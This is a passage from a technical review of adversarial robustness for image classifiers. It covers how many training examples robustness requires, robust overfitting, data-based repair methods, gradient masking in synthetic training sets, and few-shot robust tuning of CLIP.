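By contrast, Zhao and Kronqvist's repair requires correct answers for the worst-misclassified images. Their definition of an adversarial example excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack, which should keep out many mislabelled ones. Images from the middle of the ranking might still make a better repair set on CIFAR-10, and testing that would take only a few more runs of the same algorithm.

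## How many examples robustness requires

A classifier that learns from too few pictures can become accurate without becoming robust, however carefully the pictures were chosen. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple kind of data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their theorem is about learning from scratch and applies only indirectly to repair, so it does not show that 50 images are too few to repair a network.

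### Two classes and a lot of noise

The model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An image is a list of d values,

x = y·θ + noise,

where θ is a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know. The noise is Gaussian and independent for each value, with standard deviation σ. The pattern has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so d^(1/4) is about 7.4. If every entry of θ is +1 or −1 and σ = 4.5, a single value is almost useless, because the noise is 4.5 times as large as the signal.

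A simple learner averages y·x over its n training images to get weights w, then labels a new image by the sign of w·x. One training image is enough to bring the error rate on clean images down to about 0.4%. The signal adds about 3,072 to the correct class's score, while the noise mostly cancels and typically shifts the score by about 1,150 in either direction.

An attacker who can change every value by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. After one training image the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 3.7, so an attack with ε = 0.25 removes about 2,800 of the 3,072. More training images average out the noise, which leaves the attacker less to exploit:

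| Training images | Error on clean images | Error under attack, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 11% |
| 3 | Under 0.001% | 2.5% |
| 4 | Under 0.001% | 0.6% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this learner reaches 1% error under attack with a number of images proportional to ε²√d, for ε up to 0.25. For this image size, one image is enough when ε is below about 0.034. They also proved that no learning method can succeed with far fewer images. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d, any learned classifier is wrong under attack about half the time, no better than guessing.

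In the proof of the second result, the attacker uses the learner's own data. The best estimate of θ from n images is a shrunken average of those images. The attacker subtracts this estimate from images of one class and adds it to images of the other, which makes the two classes indistinguishable to anyone who has only those n images. This works as long as every entry of the estimate is within the budget. With few images, the estimate is heavily shrunk and fits easily, but it grows towards θ as n increases and eventually exceeds the budget. The same perturbation defeats every learner and works on every image of a class, so even this simple model has transferable attacks.

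For a fixed ε, the gap between accurate and robust learning therefore grows like √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. This doesn't mean that robust learning needs 55 times as many images. With ε = 0.25, ε²√d is about 3.5, close to the four images in the table. The impossibility result is also very weak at this image size. With σ = 4.5, its exact form guarantees an error of 25% after one training image only when ε is at least about 0.8. The theorem describes how the number of images required grows with image size, but its constants are unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate the number required for CIFAR-10.

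### What the theorem implies for a repair

In the theorem, n is the total number of images the learner trains on, all of them clean. In this model, a learner with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would estimate each entry of θ to within about 0.02. It would be robust at ε = 0.25 without any adversarial images.

Real networks given standard training on those 50,000 images have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, but adversarial training on the same images makes them far more robust, so a shortage of data can't be their only problem. The adversarial images in a repair set may therefore only need to help the network use information that was already in its training data. Neither the theorem nor the enormous covering count behind Zhao and Kronqvist's own theorem shows how many images this would take.

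The size of the training set still indirectly limits Zhao and Kronqvist's repair, because their repair images are altered training photographs and add no new pictures of cats or trucks. If 50,000 photographs aren't enough for high robust accuracy, a repair that uses the same photographs can't achieve it either.

Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues suggest this limit is real. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. They also trained networks on random subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. As the subsets grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The later CIFAR-10 records, which used up to 300 million generated images, fit the same explanation.

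### Why MNIST needs less data

The same paper has a second model for pictures that are almost black and white. Each value is +1 or −1 and matches the class's pattern slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs many more images to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 needs only one training image to be robust for any ε below 1, because the rounding undoes the attack.

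Thresholding also helped on real digits. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed one that computes ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)) for each pixel x, where ε is the most an attacker can change a pixel. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, ordinary training with this layer came close to the best robust accuracy then known. Mądry and colleagues had found thresholding useless without adversarial training, but they let the attacker change each pixel by three times as much. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference.

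Zhao and Kronqvist used the same budget of 0.1 on MNIST, where one fixed layer can provide most of the available robustness without any adversarial images. Their 62-point gain from 50 images is therefore a poor guide to what 50 images can do for colour photographs. The repaired networks may even have learned to ignore faint pixels, and inspecting their first-layer filters could test this.

### When adversarial training makes things worse

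With very little data, adversarial training can leave a network less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, demonstrated this for what they call directed attacks, which use their budget to hide the object itself. A person can see these changes but still recognises the object. The attacks were:

- a black square of 2 by 2 pixels, placed anywhere on a CIFAR-10 image
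- motion blur applied to a bird but not to its background
- brightening or darkening a bird but not its background.

The bird pictures came from Waterbirds, a set of water and land birds pasted onto other backgrounds. With the lighting attack, adversarial training did harm with fewer than about 200 training images and helped with more. With motion blur, it did harm at 20 images and helped at 50. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so pretraining doesn't prevent the harm from training on too few images.

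A classifier fails on an attacked picture either because it already misclassified the original or because the attack changed its prediction. Adversarial training made the bird classifier's predictions slightly less likely to change under attack, but the classifier made many more mistakes on unaltered pictures, so its total failures under attack rose.

A linear example explains the mistakes. Suppose each image has d values, where the first carries all the information about the class and the rest are noise. The two classes are 12 apart in the first value. With fewer training images than values, a classifier can separate those images using the noise alone. If the attacker may move the first value by 4.5, adversarial training in effect moves each class 4.5 towards the other, leaving them 3 apart. The best separator of the training images then gives the first value a quarter as much weight, relative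 to the noise, as it did before, so part of its resistance to changes in that value comes from relying less on it.

Clarysse and colleagues also found that searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training made the result worse, and that early stopping didn't remove the harm in the bird experiments. These findings may not apply to small ℓ∞ perturbations, which may barely change the part of an image that identifies the class. In Chi and colleagues' tests with ℓ∞ attacks, fine-tuning on 50 adversarial digits made an MNIST network much more robust. A developer repairing a classifier against stickers or bad lighting has more reason to worry about this harm, and should compare the repaired network with one fine-tuned only on clean images.

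### Robust overfitting

Even 50,000 images are few enough for adversarial training to go wrong if it runs too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images began to fall soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at pass 100. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
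|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |

Ordinary training rarely behaves like this. Developers usually train for as long as they can afford, and test accuracy keeps creeping up.

The best remedy was to stop training early. With early stopping, Mądry and colleagues' original method matched the robust accuracy reported on CIFAR-10 for TRADES, a method researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. Penalising large weights, randomly masking image patches and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping. Larger networks still overfitted. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes beat early stopping, as one would expect if the underlying problem is a shortage of data. These best results are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test images to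 choose when to stop.

Zhao and Kronqvist's algorithm has no equivalent of early stopping. Neither measure it uses to choose among candidate networks would show that robustness to new attacks had started to fall. Attacking a few hundred held-out images for each candidate would detect the drop, and would add little to the computation needed to measure the loss on all 50,000 clean images.

### Using failures to choose how to alter other images

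When failing images are scarce, a developer can use them to decide how to modify the plentiful ordinary ones. In *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) start with seven ways of altering an image, built from contrast adjustment, rotation and solarising (inverting the bright pixels). For each failing image, they use gradient descent to search for a weighted blend of the seven altered versions that the network classifies correctly. They then fit a probability distribution to the resulting weights and draw new weights from it to blend altered versions of the training images. They train the network to classify the original images correctly and to give similar answers on the blends.

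They tested this on CIFAR-10 images degraded with the same operations. The repair set was 1,000 images that the network got wrong, and the test set was the rest of its failures, so accuracy started at zero by construction:

| Method | Fine-tuning on the 1,000 failures | Fine-tuning on failures and training set |
|---|---|---|
| No altered images | 13.71% | 15.42% |
| AugMix, which draws its weights without using the failures | 22.30% | 26.30% |
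| Guided mix | 26.89% | 27.17% |

The guidance helped by 4.6 points when the failures were the only data, but by less than one point when the training set was also available. Zhao and Kronqvist's method uses the full training set, so guidance of this kind would probably add little to it. The test excluded every image the network had originally classified correctly, so it measures generalisation but not drawdown. As with the foggy digits, the results don't show how well the repair would work against a new attack, because none of the failures were adversarial.

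### Synthetic training sets

Another approach is to redesign the training images so that ordinary training on them produces a robust network. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, did this with kernel regression, a method that predicts a label from an image's similarity to each training image. With a suitable measure of similarity, it behaves like an infinitely wide neural network, and a formula gives the result of training directly. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

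1. Fit the kernel classifier to the current synthetic images.
2. Attack a batch of real images with PGD.
3. Adjust the pixels and labels of the synthetic images to reduce the classifier's error on the attacked batch.

With 5,000 synthetic digits, a kernel classifier reached 96.31% clean accuracy on MNIST and 76.62% under PGD at a budget of 0.3. Neural networks trained on larger synthetic sets, including one of 40,000 images for CIFAR-10, did even better under PGD. Then the researchers ran AutoAttack:

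| Small convolutional network | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, synthetic images | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic images | 67.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 31.5% | 26.2% |

All the apparent robustness was gradient masking. The networks had become extremely confident in nearly every answer, which made their gradients almost vanish. The training set that Ilyas and colleagues built from robust features failed in the same way at 8/255. A network of the same design, trained on a version of that set, scored 52.9% under PGD and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

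This weakens one reason for trusting Zhao and Kronqvist's gains, which is that training on a fixed set of images should not cause gradient masking. Tsilivis and colleagues used fixed images and ordinary training, and masking still appeared. Unlike Zhao and Kronqvist's images, however, theirs had been tuned against PGD over many rounds. The networks trained on these synthetic images also scored almost the same under FGSM as under PGD (67.5% and 67.0% on CIFAR-10), which is a warning sign of masking. The repaired ResNet8 showed a similar sign, but the repaired MNIST networks did not.

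### A few images per class for a large pre-trained network

Since 2024, most work on robustness from few images has started from CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and it classifies a picture by checking whether "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog" is the closer match. It needs no training on the classes it chooses between, but it is about as fragile as other networks. Across ten datasets, unmodified CLIP averaged 59.60% accuracy on clean images and 2.29% under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255.

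In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) kept CLIP's weights fixed and used adversarial images to learn extra inputs, called prompts. Their method matched the best earlier robustness on new tasks with 1% of the training data.

Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, adjusted the weights in a restricted way. They froze each weight matrix W and added the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 768 by 768 matrix and thin matrices of width 4, that means training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Training attacks the images and updates only A and B. These are the ImageNet results for the strongest training attack they tried:

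| Images per class | Clean accuracy, ordinary tuning | Clean accuracy, adversarial tuning | PGD accuracy, ordinary tuning | PGD accuracy, adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.24% | 42.88% | 4.73% | 22.38% |
| 4 | 71.52% | 65.93% | 5.12% | 45.07% |
| 16 | 73.41% | 67.00% | 5.51% | 57.56% |

Making the network robust with one image per class lowered its clean accuracy by 27 points. With 16 images per class, the drop was about six points, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so this took 16,000 images. The 57.56% accuracy under the stronger attack is also probably too high, since the same network scored 54.71% under single-step FGSM, which should be the weaker attack.

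The largest reported gains come from *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which keeps CLIP frozen and trains two small auxiliary networks. One turns the class captions into extra inputs for the image side, and the other uses the resulting description of the picture to adjust the captions. The system repeats this for 32 randomly altered views of the picture and combines the answers, giving more weight to views that agree. With 16 images per class, it averaged 65.08% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 1/255 across 11 datasets, compared with 34.61% for Zhou and colleagues' method. With one image per class, it averaged 41.13%.

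EuroSAT, one of the 11 datasets, has ten classes of satellite images, so 16 per class is only 160 images. Robust accuracy on EuroSAT was 78.57%, while unmodified CLIP had 0.03% under the shorter attack. Going by the figures alone, this result is much better than Zhao and Kronqvist's on CIFAR-10, but it used about three times as many images.

Much of the gain may not come from the training images, though. When Liu and colleagues removed both auxiliary networks and the fixed captions those networks start from, robust accuracy on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, fell from 92.01% to 84.46%, still far above unmodified CLIP's 14.67%. The 32 random views presumably account for most of the remaining improvement over unmodified CLIP, and randomness can hinder an attack without making the network more robust, as it did for Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen's repair programs.

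Stronger attacks reduced accuracy considerably. Restarting PGD eight times instead of once lowered it from 85.2% to 54.9% on pictures of pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on textures. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy on textures was 47.34% under PGD and 31.86% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Both use gradients, so the test left out the gradient-free Square Attack. Some of the gain therefore remains under a partial AutoAttack on one dataset, at half the perturbation limit usually used for CIFAR-10.

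The training also uses more adversarial images than photographs, because it creates a new adversarial image from each photograph in each of ten passes. The 160 satellite photographs therefore yield 1,600 adversarial images, 32 times as many as in Zhao and Kronqvist's largest repair set.
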